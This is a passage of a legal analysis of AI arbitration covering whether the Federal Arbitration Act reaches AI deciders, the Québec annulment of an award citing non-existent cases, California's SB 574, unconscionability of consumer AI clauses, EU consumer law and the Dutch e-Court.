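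Horton finds the legislative history less helpful because it is thin and supports both sides. The House report criticizes the cost and delay of lawsuits, which favors allowing AI, since AI is about the fastest and cheapest way to decide a dispute. But Julius Henry Cohen, who drafted the Act, told Congress that businesses would choose bankers, merchants and architects who knew their trades. Witnesses also praised arbitrators for applying industry customs where a judge would have applied the letter of the law.

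Horton accepts that the word "person" has long included companies, so parties could name an accounting firm as their arbitrator. The company behind Arbitrus could then ask to be named as arbitrator and use its software to decide. Evans answers that companies act only through human beings, so a company arbitrator still supplies a human decision. That seems right, but it means the argument can't rest on dictionary definitions alone. It also needs the premise that arbitration requires a human being's judgment.

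### The reply from purpose

The law professor Szalai (2025) concludes in *Stranger Disputes* that the Act would "govern and support" an AI arbitrator, based on its history, values, policy and text. On this view, both an agreement made before any dispute and the resulting award should bind the parties. As Evans describes the argument, merchants' organisations pressed for the Act because they wanted cheap and quick decisions, and its idea of arbitration is open enough for parties to get those decisions from AI. Szalai still thinks AI arbitrators are unsuitable for consumer and workplace disputes.

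Evans (2026), in *The Silicon Arbiter—Part II*, responds by citing *Hall Street v. Mattel*, a 2008 Supreme Court decision that parties cannot add to the Act's grounds for cancelling an award. Evans argues that if parties can't change section 10 by agreement, they can't change the meaning of "arbitrator" either. Folkman relies on the same case. But the argument works only if "arbitrator" already excludes machines, which Szalai disputes. *Hall Street* still shows that consent has limits under the Act, a point Broyde and Mei do not concede.

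Horton and Folkman have the better textual argument, and the present Supreme Court cares a great deal about wording. But the Court has also long read the FAA generously, and it has repeatedly used the phrase "enforce the agreement according to its terms." Folkman won't predict the result. He once worked on a case about whether parties to an arbitration could contract around a treaty on serving legal papers, and he suspects that the courts' fondness for arbitration affected the outcome. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), sees the force of the "according to its terms" argument but calls enforcement questionable if no human signs off.

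Evans also makes a fallback argument, which is constitutional. A court that confirms an award puts the state's power behind it, and Evans doubts that due process allows this if no mind ever considered the parties' arguments. Courts have been unreceptive to such claims. Horton cites decisions holding that private arbitration involves no state action, even when a court enforces the agreement to arbitrate.

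### If the Act does not apply

Horton and Evans agree on what the word means but disagree about what follows from it. Horton thinks a gap in federal law lets each state decide whether to enforce agreements to use an AI decider. He favors this result because states could hardly limit AI arbitration if the FAA covered it, as the Act overrides state laws that are hostile to arbitration. In his view, a national ban would be too broad, since it would stop two equally powerful companies from sending a dispute to an algorithm if they wished.

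Horton admits that his reading might at first amount to a nationwide ban. State arbitration statutes also enforce only agreements for "arbitration", and roughly twenty states have adopted a model law that defines an arbitrator as "an individual". Firms in those states would have to wait for their legislatures to act. Horton thinks states would act if the benefits became clear.

Evans would send the question to Congress. A new law might require parties to agree specifically to an AI decider, so that a clause in standard terms would not be enough. It might also require systems to explain their decisions and pass tests for bias, and reserve some disputes, such as employment discrimination claims, for human deciders. The most interesting proposal would let courts examine how the system works as well as the award in front of them. This would allow them to look for an error repeated across hundreds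 of payment disputes, which is very hard to see in one award.

### When a person signs

The dispute over coverage matters most for services like Arbitrus. When AI drafts an award for a human arbitrator, the question is instead whether that person did enough. Horton imagines a service in which an algorithm decides a case first and a person can veto the result, which is close to what the AAA now offers. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a criminal sentencing case, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a computer-generated risk score as long as it did not determine the outcome. Horton suggests a similar rule for arbitrators, who could use AI as long as they don't treat its answer as conclusive.

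The test in Evans is whether the arbitrator exercised independent judgment over the substance of the award. That requires the arbitrator to review the draft, have the knowledge and evidence needed to evaluate it, be free to reject it, and take responsibility for the result. Someone who only looks for obvious mistakes, or has no time for more, is not acting as an arbitrator in Evans's sense.

Evans puts the AAA's process on the acceptable side of this line, and Folkman considers it probably, though not certainly, consistent with the Act. As the process is written, they are right, because the arbitrator has the whole file and may rewrite anything. But Evans's test concerns what an arbitrator actually did with a particular draft, and the parties have almost no way to find that out. A court could therefore approve the process without learning whether an individual award met the test.

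### Two complaints about AI that nobody agreed to

In the Québec case *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec* (2026), the losing party was able to show what had happened because the arbitrator left evidence in the award. ARIHQ is an association of private operators that house and care for adults within the public health system. Under its 2018 agreement with the health ministry, disputes went to arbitration. In 2021 one of its members, the Osman Health Centre, asked for retroactive payments and the public health authority refused. The agreement allowed 90 days for a written notice of disagreement. ARIHQ sent its notice nearly three years later, claiming about C$1.2 million.

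The arbitrator dismissed the claim as too late in an award of 8 August 2025. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, the analysis cited five sources that did not exist (three court cases, an academic article and an arbitral award) and a real labour tribunal decision that did not support the point. Arbitration Matters' *Arbitrator’s use of AI in award undermined arbitral process, justified annulment* adds that the parties had supplied all the other authorities in the award.

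ARIHQ and Osman asked the Québec Superior Court to annul the award on two grounds. One was legal error. They argued that the 90-day deadline unlawfully shortened the three-year period in Québec's Civil Code. The court rejected this, because an application to annul is not an appeal and an arbitrator's mistake of law is no reason to annul. It also thought the deadline was valid.

The other ground succeeded. Québec law lets a court annul an award if the arbitration did not follow the applicable procedure. The court inferred from the false citations that the arbitrator had probably handed part of the decision to an AI system, and it gave three reasons why an arbitrator may not do that. The parties chose this arbitrator and are entitled to have that person decide. They are also entitled to the arbitrator's own written reasons, which show that someone considered their arguments. Finally, arbitrators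 must keep their deliberations secret so that the award reflects their own opinion, which it does not if something else does the reasoning.

The court did not forbid arbitrators to use AI, and it said that a false citation would not always justify setting aside an award. A judge has to ask how serious the defect was and whether it could have affected the result. Here the invented cases were central to the reasoning, and checking them might have led the arbitrator to reconsider. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* reports that the court gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator and describes the judgment as apparently the first by a state court to set aside an AI-drafted award.

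It is a little strange that the court annulled an award whose conclusion it thought was legally sound, since the new arbitrator could well dismiss the claim again. The court would have let a wrong conclusion stand if the arbitrator had reached it without help. ARIHQ won the right to a decision by a person, and whether the original decision was correct had little bearing on that.

In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a similar US case, the claimant accused an AAA arbitrator of exceeding his authority by combining claims without consent and by using ChatGPT to decide a dispute with Valve, a video game company, in 2024. A federal court in California dismissed the petition in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on the use of ChatGPT. Federal courts hear disputes about federal law, or disputes between citizens of different states over more than $75,000, and the court found that this was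 neither. The subcontractor's $18,000 case would face the same obstacle and would normally belong in a state court.

*ARIHQ* probably would not have come out the same way under the FAA. Horton told Bloomberg Government that US courts generally can't examine an arbitrator's reasoning and that he doubted an invented citation alone would be enough to cancel an award.

### Parties who did agree

In both cases the complaint was about AI that nobody had agreed to. The parties in Québec had chosen a person to decide, and the court found that they did not get one. A party that chose the AI system would find it hard to make that complaint. Arbitration Matters concludes that parties may entrust part or all of the decision to AI, and that a court following *ARIHQ* would then have very little room to annul the award.

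Wolters Kluwer reads the judgment more broadly, as a reminder that AI may assist arbitrators but cannot replace them, and holds that the integrity of arbitration depends on a human decision-maker. The court's concern for public confidence in justice gives this reading some support, since two firms can't waive that confidence for everyone else. But the narrower reading is better. The court annulled the award because the applicable procedure wasn't followed. Most of its reasons start from what the parties were entitled to expect, and firms that agree to an AI decision expect one.

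The reasoning would still protect parties who opted for an AI-drafted award, because they agreed to an award that a human had reviewed. If an AAA arbitrator signed a draft unread, the subcontractor could argue, as ARIHQ did, that the person it relied on had not decided the case. Proving this would be harder than in Québec, where the award cited cases that don't exist. The AAA built its system to look up passages in a fixed collection of texts, which should make such citations rarer. A draft that misread the payment clause would cite real authorities and make a plausible mistake, which a court would see as an ordinary error of law. The Québec court refused to correct an error of that kind.

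The main text for awards that cross borders is the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty under which countries enforce each other's arbitration awards. It lets a court refuse enforcement if the tribunal or the procedure departed from the parties' agreement. Wolters Kluwer notes that Québec's rule closely mirrors this one, so *ARIHQ* might influence courts elsewhere. Two firms that agreed to an AI decider could not object to its use on this ground, but a court could still refuse to enforce the award on grounds of public policy. Evans and Folkman both leave open how the Convention applies to a decision that no human made.

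Some countries have settled part of the question by requiring arbitrators to be natural persons, meaning humans rather than companies. Portugal and the Netherlands do this. So does France, but only in domestic cases; its law on international arbitration lets parties appoint a legal entity. Under Scotland's statute, "only an individual" may be an arbitrator, and Horton cites a 2015 English court decision to the same effect. Evans reports a survey of eleven jurisdictions, including Singapore, India and the United Kingdom, which found none that clearly provides for a robot arbitrator.

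Evans treats these rules as an international consensus that supports a human-only reading of the FAA. They could equally support Szalai, since they show that a legislature can expressly require a human arbitrator, and Congress never did. Most of these rules were presumably drafted with companies in mind rather than software, but they are still a problem for anyone selling automated awards. Even if a Dutch builder and a Dutch subcontractor both wanted an automated award, the law would not recognise their chosen system as an arbitrator.

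### California's rule

California has gone further than any of these by regulating what a human arbitrator may leave to AI. The governor signed Senate Bill 574 on 30 September 2026, after the Assembly passed it 75 to 0 and the Senate 39 to 0. It has no urgency clause, so it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text, printed on GovBuddy's bill-tracking page *SB 574* (2026), adds section 1282.1 to the Code of Civil Procedure. Under that section, an arbitrator "shall not delegate any part of their decisionmaking process" to a generative AI tool. Arbitrators also may not rely on AI-generated information from outside the record without first telling the parties and, as far as practical, letting them comment.

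The section has no exception for parties who agree. It applies equally to a phone company's subscriber who never read the clause and to two construction firms with lawyers. It also sets no penalty, so a losing party would have to persuade a court that breaking the rule fits one of California's existing grounds for cancelling an award.

The AAA's process looks like a fairly clear breach of the rule against delegation. Under its own rules, the AI system makes a "preliminary decision" and writes the first draft of the reasons, and it's hard to see how that isn't part of deciding. The AAA's one decent reply is that arbitrators can delegate only powers they already hold. In this process the parties themselves give the first decision to the AI, so the arbitrator's job starts with the review and nobody delegates anything. A court might accept this argument, but it would let providers avoid most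 of the rule by drafting their consent clauses well.

Legislators had considered a stricter version of the bill. *SB 574 (Umberg)* (2026), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes that version, which would also have barred arbitrators from replacing their own analysis of the facts, law and evidence with AI, and from delegating any task to AI if doing so could influence a decision. It closely followed a guideline from the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators, a professional body. The committee's analyst thought these clauses mostly repeated the basic ban, in which case removing them changed little. But one of the removed clauses, on tasks that could influence a decision, was the hardest for the AAA to get around.

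Oddly, the rule may not cover full automation. It binds "an arbitrator", and Arbitrus has no human arbitrator who could delegate anything. If software can't be an arbitrator under California law, an Arbitrus ruling would not violate section 1282.1, but it might not be an enforceable award. The section would then restrict services that keep a person involved, while the enforceability of rulings made without one would remain as uncertain as before.

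The AAA registered its position on the bill as "oppose unless amended". In its letter, it said that parts of the bill matched its own standards for AI, and it asked for "thoughtful calibration" so that the safeguards would not hinder new technologies that serve the parties. In the portion that the committee printed, the AAA did not explicitly argue for exempting consenting parties, which is surprising because that is its strongest point. Horton's objection to a national ban also applies here, since a rule that protects employees and consumers from a powerful company does little for two firms of similar strength.

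One supporter of the bill, the campaign group Oakland Privacy, did address consent, but in relation to lawyers putting people's personal data into public AI systems. It argued that agreement to this counts for little because anyone involved in a lawsuit is under some pressure. That fairly describes the tenant who needs her deposit back, but it describes the contractor and the subcontractor much less well. California could have let parties with lawyers opt in after a dispute had arisen.

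How much of this survives may depend on the FAA. The Supreme Court has struck down state rules that single out arbitration or interfere with its "fundamental attributes", and in 1987 it set aside a California statute that kept wage claims out of arbitration. Broyde and Mei rely on that case to assure parties that state law can't stop them from choosing AI. Horton told Bloomberg Government in February, while the bill was still pending, that a categorical ban on AI in arbitration would risk being set aside too. California can reply that section 1282.1 regulates how arbitrators behave, as states already do through ethics rules, and doesn't stop anyone from arbitrating.

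Which side wins depends partly on whether Horton or Szalai is right about the word "arbitrator". If Horton is right, a fully automated process falls outside the FAA, and California may restrict it as it likes. The FAA would still protect an AI-drafted award that a human arbitrator has properly reviewed, because that counts as arbitration by a person, so the state's rule is most vulnerable there. If Szalai is right, the FAA protects both. The first test will probably come when the loser of an AAA case in California asks a state court to cancel the award under the new section and the winner invokes the FAA.

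## Standard-form contracts and unconscionability

Unconscionability is a contract-law defence against terms that one side obtained unfairly and that are unfair in content. It is the main defence for a phone company's subscriber who clicked "I agree" and learns during a billing dispute that an AI system will decide it. The doctrine is older than California's ban on delegating decisions to AI and, unlike the ban, lets judges treat that subscriber differently from two construction firms contracting with each other.

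In a 2019 study that Horton cites, Szalai found arbitration clauses in the consumer contracts of 81% of Fortune 100 companies. Most of the important cases come from California, whose courts decide far more unconscionability disputes than other states' courts do, according to *Sliding Scales of Justice*, a study of the state's approach.

### Two halves and a sliding scale

The leading case is the California Supreme Court's *Armendariz v. Foundation Health Psychcare Services, Inc.* (2000). Former employees sued for wrongful termination, and their employer invoked an arbitration clause. The clause required the employees, but not the employer, to arbitrate their claims, and it limited the employees' damages to lost wages. The court upheld the trial judge's decision to throw out the whole agreement.

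The procedural half of the doctrine concerns how the parties came to agree. Judges look for oppression, meaning that the weaker side had no real chance to negotiate, and for surprise, such as a term buried in a long form. The substantive half concerns whether the term itself is too harsh or one-sided. A party needs to show some of each, but the worse the term, the less evidence of unfair bargaining a judge requires, and vice versa.

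Consumers can usually show some procedural unfairness, because a take-it-or-leave-it form already counts. In the California Supreme Court's *Sanchez v. Valencia Holding Co* (2015), a car buyer signed or initialled the front of a 26-inch sheet in eight places, while the arbitration clause was at the bottom of the back. The court cited a federal survey in which fewer than 7% of credit card customers with arbitration clauses knew that they could not sue in court. Employees can be in a worse position. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) reports a case in which a new employee received 31 documents on her first day and had to complete them all before she could start work. The court refused to enforce the arbitration agreement among them.

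Lower courts had disagreed about whether tiny print counts toward both procedural and substantive unconscionability. In February 2026, the California Supreme Court held in *Fuentes v. Empire Nissan, Inc.* that it counts only toward the procedural kind, although judges must then read the terms especially closely. By the same logic, a company that doesn't explain how its AI adjudicator works probably adds only to procedural unconscionability, and a subscriber would still have to show that the terms themselves are unfair.

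Substantive unconscionability is harder to prove than procedural unconscionability. *Sanchez* requires much more than "a simple old-fashioned bad bargain" and lets the stronger party keep some extra protection if it has a legitimate commercial need. Judges also assess a contract as of the day the parties made it, so a bad result later does not by itself make the terms unconscionable.

*Armendariz* also set minimum standards for arbitration clauses that employers impose on certain claims under employment statutes. Employees must be able to recover the damages the statute allows and obtain enough evidence to argue their case, the arbitrator must give a written decision that a court can review, and the employer must pay the costs unique to arbitration. These standards generally do not apply when an employee knowingly and voluntarily agrees to arbitrate after the dispute has arisen. Timing, one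 of the conditions of meaningful consent, therefore also matters legally. The subcontractor that joined the AI process after the owner failed to pay, when ordinary arbitration was available, would have very little ground for a challenge under this doctrine.

### What federal law leaves to the states

The FAA requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements except on grounds that would defeat any contract. Unconscionability is one of those grounds, but a state court can't apply it more harshly to arbitration agreements than to other contracts. The Supreme Court went further in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011). Vincent and Liza Concepcion had paid $30.22 in sales tax on phones that AT&T advertised as free. They joined a class action, a single lawsuit on behalf of many people, although their contract forbade it. California treated such bans as unconscionable in most form contracts involving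 small sums. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the FAA overrode California's rule because class procedures interfere with the "fundamental attributes" of arbitration.

The California Supreme Court lists low cost, speed and the freedom to choose expert adjudicators among those attributes. Sellers of AI arbitration advertise its low cost and speed, so a state rule that AI arbitration is always unconscionable for consumers would run the same risk under the FAA as a categorical ban. A rule against one-sided appeals is much safer, and *Sanchez* treats it as having survived *Concepcion*.

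A law requiring a prominent warning or Kim's "specific assent" to an AI arbitrator could be struck down. In 1996 the Supreme Court struck down a Montana statute that made companies announce arbitration clauses in underlined capitals on the first page. However, *Concepcion* left states some room to require companies to highlight bans on class actions.

### Who decides whether the clause is fair

Many contracts also contain a delegation clause, which gives the arbitrator the power to decide whether the arbitration agreement is valid. In a fully automated service, the AI system would then rule on whether the agreement that appointed it was fair.

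The Supreme Court enforced a delegation clause in *Rent-A-Center v. Jackson* (2010). Antonio Jackson had sued his employer for discrimination and argued that the arbitration agreement was unconscionable. The Court treated the delegation clause as a separate agreement and held that a judge must enforce it unless the challenger attacks that clause specifically. Jackson had attacked the agreement as a whole, so his objections went to the arbitrator. A subscriber without a lawyer would probably also fail to challenge the clause itself.

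People with good lawyers have a way around this. *Heckman v. Live Nation Entertainment, Inc.* (2024), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, lets a party point to terms elsewhere in the contract, as long as they explain how those terms make the delegation itself unfair. The subscriber could object to the delegation clause, as well as to the rest, because a system that the company chose and helped to train would also decide the question of validity.

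*Coinbase v. Suski* (2024) gives judges another way to intervene. Users of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, had accepted terms that let an arbitrator decide whether a dispute must be arbitrated. Some later entered a sweepstakes whose rules sent disputes to California's courts. The Supreme Court held unanimously that a judge must decide which contract governs. If a phone company's original terms sent disputes to the courts and a later contract sends them to an AI system, the company may not be able to let the system decide which contract governs.

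### Appeals that only one side can use

Arbitration awards normally can't be appealed on the merits, so a party that wants a right of appeal has to put it in the contract. In consumer and employment contracts, the company writes the terms. In *Beynon*, a 1980 California case, a medical group's contract let the group, but not its patients, reject an award and start again. The court called this close to "heads I win, tails you lose".

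Companies then tried more neutral wording. In *Saika* (1996), the contract let either the doctor or the patient reject an award of $25,000 or more and go to trial. The court told the doctor to "get real", because a patient who had won that much would almost never want to start over. It ordered the lower court to confirm the patient's $325,000 award.

The California Supreme Court's *Little v. Auto Stiegler, Inc.* (2003) applied the same reasoning to an appeal before a second arbitrator. Alexander Little, a service manager at a car dealership, said the dealership had fired him for investigating and reporting warranty fraud. His contract let either side appeal an award above $50,000. The dealership's supporters argued that smaller awards were not worth appealing. The court answered that an employee would compare the cost of an appeal with the value of the claim, not with the arbitrator's award.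 An employee with a valuable claim has good reason to appeal if the arbitrator misunderstands the law and awards nothing, but this clause didn't let him. The subcontractor whose claim fails because the system misread the payment clause is in the same position.

A company can avoid the problem fairly easily. In *Sanchez*, the buyer of a used Mercedes could appeal an award of nothing, and the dealer could appeal an award above $100,000. GMSR, the law firm for the winning side, says in *Sanchez v. Valencia Holding Co., LLC* that most California car dealers used the same contract. The court upheld the clause because nothing in the record suggested that dealers would appeal under it more often than buyers. It also let the dealer alone appeal an injunction, an order to stop or change a practice, because it could affect the dealer's whole business. And it upheld a rule that whoever appeals must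 advance the cost of three arbitrators, because the buyer had not shown that he couldn't afford it.

The court added that the contract did not have to offer an appeal, but any appeal it did offer could not unreasonably favor one side. This limits what the doctrine can do for error correction, because judges applying it compare what each party gets, and a contract that denies both parties an appeal treats them equally. In *Little*, the court struck out the appeal and enforced the rest of the agreement, so neither side could appeal.

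### Ticketmaster's test cases

After *Concepcion*, lawyers for consumers began to file thousands of individual arbitration claims at once, each with fees that the company usually had to pay. Companies call the tactic abusive. The Atlantic Legal Foundation, which backed Live Nation, says in *ALF Urges Supreme Court To Enforce Arbitration Agreements* that it puts massive pressure on them to settle. In 2021 Live Nation and its ticket-selling subsidiary, Ticketmaster, responded by moving their customers to New Era ADR, a start-up that had opened the year before.

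New Era's rules grouped similar claims into a batch. One arbitrator decided three test cases, and the rulings became "precedent" for every other claim in the batch and for claims that people filed later. The other customers could not take part in the test cases or see the evidence, and New Era deleted the records after 60 days. Ticketmaster was a party to all three test cases, so it knew what had happened in them. Customers had no right to demand documents from the company. Their closing arguments were limited to about five pages, while Live Nation's appeal brief, on threshold questions alone, took 82.

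The Ninth Circuit refused to enforce any of it. Ticketmaster had given itself the power to change the terms without notice and applied the changes to tickets people had already bought. Customers often had to return to the website to use those tickets, which meant accepting the new terms. The court also objected to the limits on evidence, to New Era's control over the choice of arbitrator, and to a right of appeal that applied only when an arbitrator granted an injunction. *Sanchez* had accepted a similar appeal provision in a dispute between one buyer and one dealer, but Ticketmaster could contest thousands of claims in a single proceeding, and only it would want to appeal.

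Live Nation argued that arbitrators were free not to follow the test cases. The judges thought it nearly impossible that arbitrators would depart from them often, because that would defeat the scheme's purpose. An AI system that misreads a clause can similarly carry the error into later cases, even without a rule of precedent. A later claimant may know nothing about the earlier cases, while the company has been a party to all of them.

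The comparison with Ticketmaster's precedent rule is imperfect. Each claimant before an AI system can still argue her whole case, and a human arbitrator may catch the mistake. Ticketmaster's rule was also a term that anyone could read, whereas the misreading is in the software. A subscriber would need a record of many cases to prove that the system always decided the point the same way, and confidentiality makes such a record hard to assemble.

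*Heckman* remains in force. The Ninth Circuit refused a rehearing in December 2024, and Bloomberg Law's *Live Nation Rejected by Supreme Court in Consumer Antitrust Case* (2025) reports that the Supreme Court turned down Live Nation's appeal without comment on 6 October 2025, which does not amount to an endorsement of the decision. Class Defense Blog's *Ninth Circuit holds that arbitration agreement adopting New Era's mass arbitration rules* (2024), which takes the business side, calls the decision flawed and says it depends on New Era's unusual rules. The claim about New Era's rules is partly right, since the judges relied on several bad terms together and on extreme procedural unfairness.

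The court also held, for a reason that could matter more for AI, that the FAA does not protect New Era's mass procedure at all, because Congress in 1925 had in mind two parties and an informal hearing. Judge VanDyke, who would have decided the case on this ground alone, thought that a contract plainly could not bring a game of ping-pong under the Act by calling it "arbitration." Horton's argument that the FAA requires a human decider depends on the same kind of limit on what counts as arbitration, though VanDyke was not writing about machines.

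### A phone company's AI clause

Suppose a phone company's terms send every dispute to an AI system run by a vendor the company chooses. The company supplies its past arbitration awards as training data and may change the model at any time. It may appeal any award above $5,000 to a human panel, but the subscriber may not appeal at all. Most disputes are about a few hundred dollars.

The appeal is the term most likely to fail. It is the *Benyon* clause with a minimum sum added, and opening it to "either party" would only make it the *Little* clause. It would do harm even if the company hardly ever loses $5,000, because a subscriber whose $20,000 identity-theft claim the system wrongly dismissed could not appeal, while the company always could if she won. Letting her appeal an award of nothing on affordable terms would bring the clause close to the one in *Sanchez* and might well save it. Without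 that change, the harm could spread through training. If the vendor retrained the system on awards as the panel had corrected them, the corrections would include large mistakes in customers' favor and none in the company's.

The company's power to change the model would probably be unenforceable as written. California courts already object to clauses that tie arbitration to rules which may change, and *Heckman* treats changes that reach existing disputes as procedurally unconscionable even on their own. Replacing the model changes the decider, which is arguably worse than changing a filing deadline. The company has a legitimate need to update its software, but it could do so by giving notice and keeping the old model for disputes that have already arisen. Since a judge assesses the contract as of signing, the company couldn't defend an unlimited power by showing that the new model turned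 out better.

Choosing the vendor is probably lawful by itself. Companies routinely name arbitration providers in their forms, and those providers have their own rules on bias. The choice is harder to defend when the customer has no say over the individual decision-maker. New Era could override a customer's decision to disqualify an arbitrator, which California law forbids, and the court counted this against Ticketmaster. It did not decide whether New Era was biased towards the companies that paid for its subscriptions. An older case, *Hooters v. Phillips* (1999), suggests a limit. The restaurant chain drew up the list of arbitrators itself and could rewrite the rules without notice. A federal appeals court refused to make an employee arbitrate because Hooters had broken its own promise to provide a fair process. If the phone company can adjust the system or dismiss the vendor after a run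 of losses, its clause starts to resemble the one in *Hooters*.

The training term is the hardest to predict, because none of these cases involved training data. If most earlier customers lost because they had no lawyer and little evidence, a system trained on past awards may learn that customers usually lose. The company could also leave out awards it disliked. *Heckman* notes that a party who objects to an arbitrator ordinarily needs to find out about that person's background and conflicts, and an AI system's training set is part of its background. A court would probably strike the term if the company alone chose the awards and the subscriber couldn't examine them. It might accept the term if the vendor trained on awards from many companies and published how it selected them.

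Part of the clause might still survive. Judges can sever a bad term and enforce the rest, as they did in *Little*, or refuse to enforce anything, as in *Armendariz*, where several defects suggested a plan to create an inferior forum. The Ninth Circuit's opinion says at one point that multiple bad clauses favor severance, but this is presumably a slip, since the California decisions it cites point the other way. Gibson Dunn's *Ramirez v. Charter Communications, Inc* (2024), a law firm's summary of a later California decision, reports that judges may not simply count the bad terms and must consider the circumstances as a whole.

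Here a judge could strike the appeal term, the training term and the power to swap models, and still send the subscriber to an AI system. The subscriber's contract would be fairer, but she would have no appeal. *Courts should stop rescuing unlawful arbitration agreements* (Nelson, 2026), which is about employees, opposes saving agreements in this way. A company risks little by including unfair terms if the worst a court will do is remove them.

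### Would she otherwise have any claim?

The best defence of the AI clause is that, without it, the subscriber would realistically get nothing. Judge Posner once wrote that "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30". If an AI system could decide the case in a day for almost no money, people who now give up might bring a claim. AT&T's arbitration clause in *Concepcion* was unusually generous. The company paid the fees for any claim that wasn't frivolous, and it promised at least $7,500 to a customer whose award beat its last settlement offer. The trial judge thought customers were better off under the clause than in a class action.

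Few consumers used arbitration even when providers limited what they had to pay. The U.S. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau counted only about 600 cases a year in the consumer finance markets it studied between 2010 and 2012. An AI decider lowers the cost of the ruling, which the company often pays anyway, but a customer has to notice the overcharge and believe that complaining is worth the time. Price can still matter where the consumer has to pay. When California changed its law on consumer arbitration fees in 2002, legislative staff cited a study in which many people dropped complaints because they couldn't afford to pursue them.

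Cheap rulings would also reduce the pressure that mass arbitration puts on companies to settle. If 10,000 subscribers file claims and the company owes $2,000 in fees on each, it faces a $20 million bill before any claim is decided. At $20 a claim, the bill would be $200,000. The company would lose a reason to settle weak claims, and subscribers with good claims would lose much of their leverage. Horton names the pressure from these fees as a reason for companies to automate.

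Even if cheap AI arbitration leads to more claims, that justifies only the terms that keep it cheap. Letting only the company appeal saves the subscriber nothing, and neither does keeping the training set secret. A clause that gives neither side an appeal is easier to defend this way, because appeals cost money. But the subscriber then relies entirely on the system's accuracy, which the company should be ready to prove.

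### The European rule

European Union law mostly avoids this case-by-case inquiry for consumers. Under Directive 93/13, from 1993, unfair terms do not bind consumers in contracts they did not individually negotiate. The directive's list of suspect terms includes those that hinder a consumer's right to go to court, particularly by sending disputes exclusively to arbitration outside the ordinary legal rules. The list is only a guide, so national courts still decide whether a particular term is unfair.

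In *Mostaza Claro* (2006), the EU's Court of Justice held that a national court must annul an arbitration award if the arbitration clause is unfair, even if the consumer never raised that objection with the arbitrators. A Spanish customer had left her phone contract before the minimum subscription ended, and the company took her to arbitration under its standard terms. She argued the merits, lost, and only then objected to the clause. An American subscriber who did the same would risk having waived the objection.

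The 2013 Directive on consumer dispute resolution (2013/11) is more direct, although it covers only approved dispute bodies. A consumer's agreement to use such a body does not bind her if she made it before the dispute arose and it would take away her right to sue. A decision that the body imposes can bind her only if she knew in advance that it would be binding and specifically accepted this. In 2023 the European Commission proposed adding a right to have a person review the outcome of an automated procedure.

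A phone company could therefore offer European subscribers a quick AI ruling, but its standard terms generally couldn't make them give up the right to go to court. That is close to the arrangement that would help the tenant most. Someone with a $30 claim still won't go to court, so the European rule helps people with larger losses more. It doesn't help the subcontractor, because both Directives protect only consumers.

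### Clauses that reach unrelated disputes

California's SB 82 narrows dispute clauses in consumer contracts in a different way, by confining them to disputes about the goods, services, money or credit that the contract provides. Written by the same senator as the later bill on AI and arbitrators, it became law on 6 October 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB82*, 2025) and took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Reed Smith gives the example of a gym whose van hits a member in a grocery store parking lot. The gym may no longer be able to use the membership agreement to send the injury claim to arbitration.

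The statute should stop the phone company from sending a similar injury claim to its AI system. Reed Smith expects judges to decide such questions even where the contract has a delegation clause. A claim that the company misused the subscriber's personal data is harder to classify. Companies will also argue that the FAA overrides SB 82, as it overrode the rule in *Concepcion*. California can answer that the statute still allows arbitration of every dispute that is about the contract. That includes a dispute over the subscriber's phone bill, where she still has to rely on unconscionability.

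## Defaults, silence and how many people opt in

The phone company's subscriber can end up before an AI adjudicator in three ways. She may opt in by choosing the process when someone offers it. She may fail to opt out by missing the deadline to refuse a process that the company's terms already name. Or she may default by never answering the claim.

Opting in, failing to opt out and defaulting each leave a complete record. If she opts in, the provider keeps a log of her click. If she fails to opt out, it keeps the terms, a copy of the letter announcing the deadline, and the date the deadline passed. If she defaults, it has proof that the summons was sent and no defence from her. Only the click records something she did. Her silence in the other two cases might mean that she read the letter and didn't mind, but it might equally mean that she had moved house, was afraid to open the envelope,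 or knew she couldn't pay and saw no point in replying.

A state court can give judgment against someone who never turns up, and doesn't have to decide what their silence means. A private provider that wants to handle unpaid bills in bulk needs the customer's agreement. The obvious place to get it is the standard terms, and a Dutch company built a business on doing so.

### The Dutch e-Court

The private company e-Court opened in 2010 to decide civil disputes online, most of them about unpaid bills. *Geschillen als handelswaar* ("Disputes as merchandise"; Bauw 2018), a critical history by a law professor at Utrecht, shows that the company had trouble with consent from the start. Its first decisions were "binding advice", which under Dutch law has only the force of a contract, so a creditor could not send a bailiff to collect on one. The company therefore had notaries write each decision into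 a deed, which a bailiff could enforce. It treated a clause in the creditor's standard terms as the customer's consent to the deed.

In 2011 the junior justice minister objected that customers had not chosen e-Court deliberately and freely, which notaries have a duty to check. The professional bodies for notaries and bailiffs then forbade their members to cooperate, and e-Court moved to arbitration.

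A Dutch creditor needs a court's permission to enforce an arbitration award. Judges turned down two early requests, according to the legal news site Advocatie, because nothing showed that the defendants had been able to defend themselves. The defendants had not answered an offer to arbitrate, and the judges held that their silence was not tacit agreement to stay out of the state courts.

A clause in standard terms gets around that ruling, because the customer is treated as having agreed when she bought the product, and her later silence only leaves that agreement in place. Dutch law accepts such a clause in a consumer contract if the company gives the customer at least a month to choose the state court instead. By e-Court's own count, 94% of Dutch health insurers had the clause in their terms by January 2018. Basic health insurance is compulsory in the Netherlands, so a customer who disliked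 the clause had few other insurers to choose from.

e-Court attracted insurers mainly by its price. In 2018, according to Van Gelder's *Online Dispute Resolution*, a company with a claim between €500 and €5,000 paid €85 at e-Court and €476 at the state court. For claims below €500, the state court charged only €119 and was cheaper overall, because an e-Court award still needed a judge's permission, which cost extra. e-Court was not quicker either. It promised a ruling within eight weeks, while a study of 299 debt cases from 2012 had found that the state courts gave judgment against absent debtors in 26 days on average. Van Gelder attributes the slower pace to the month that the law gives consumers to opt out.

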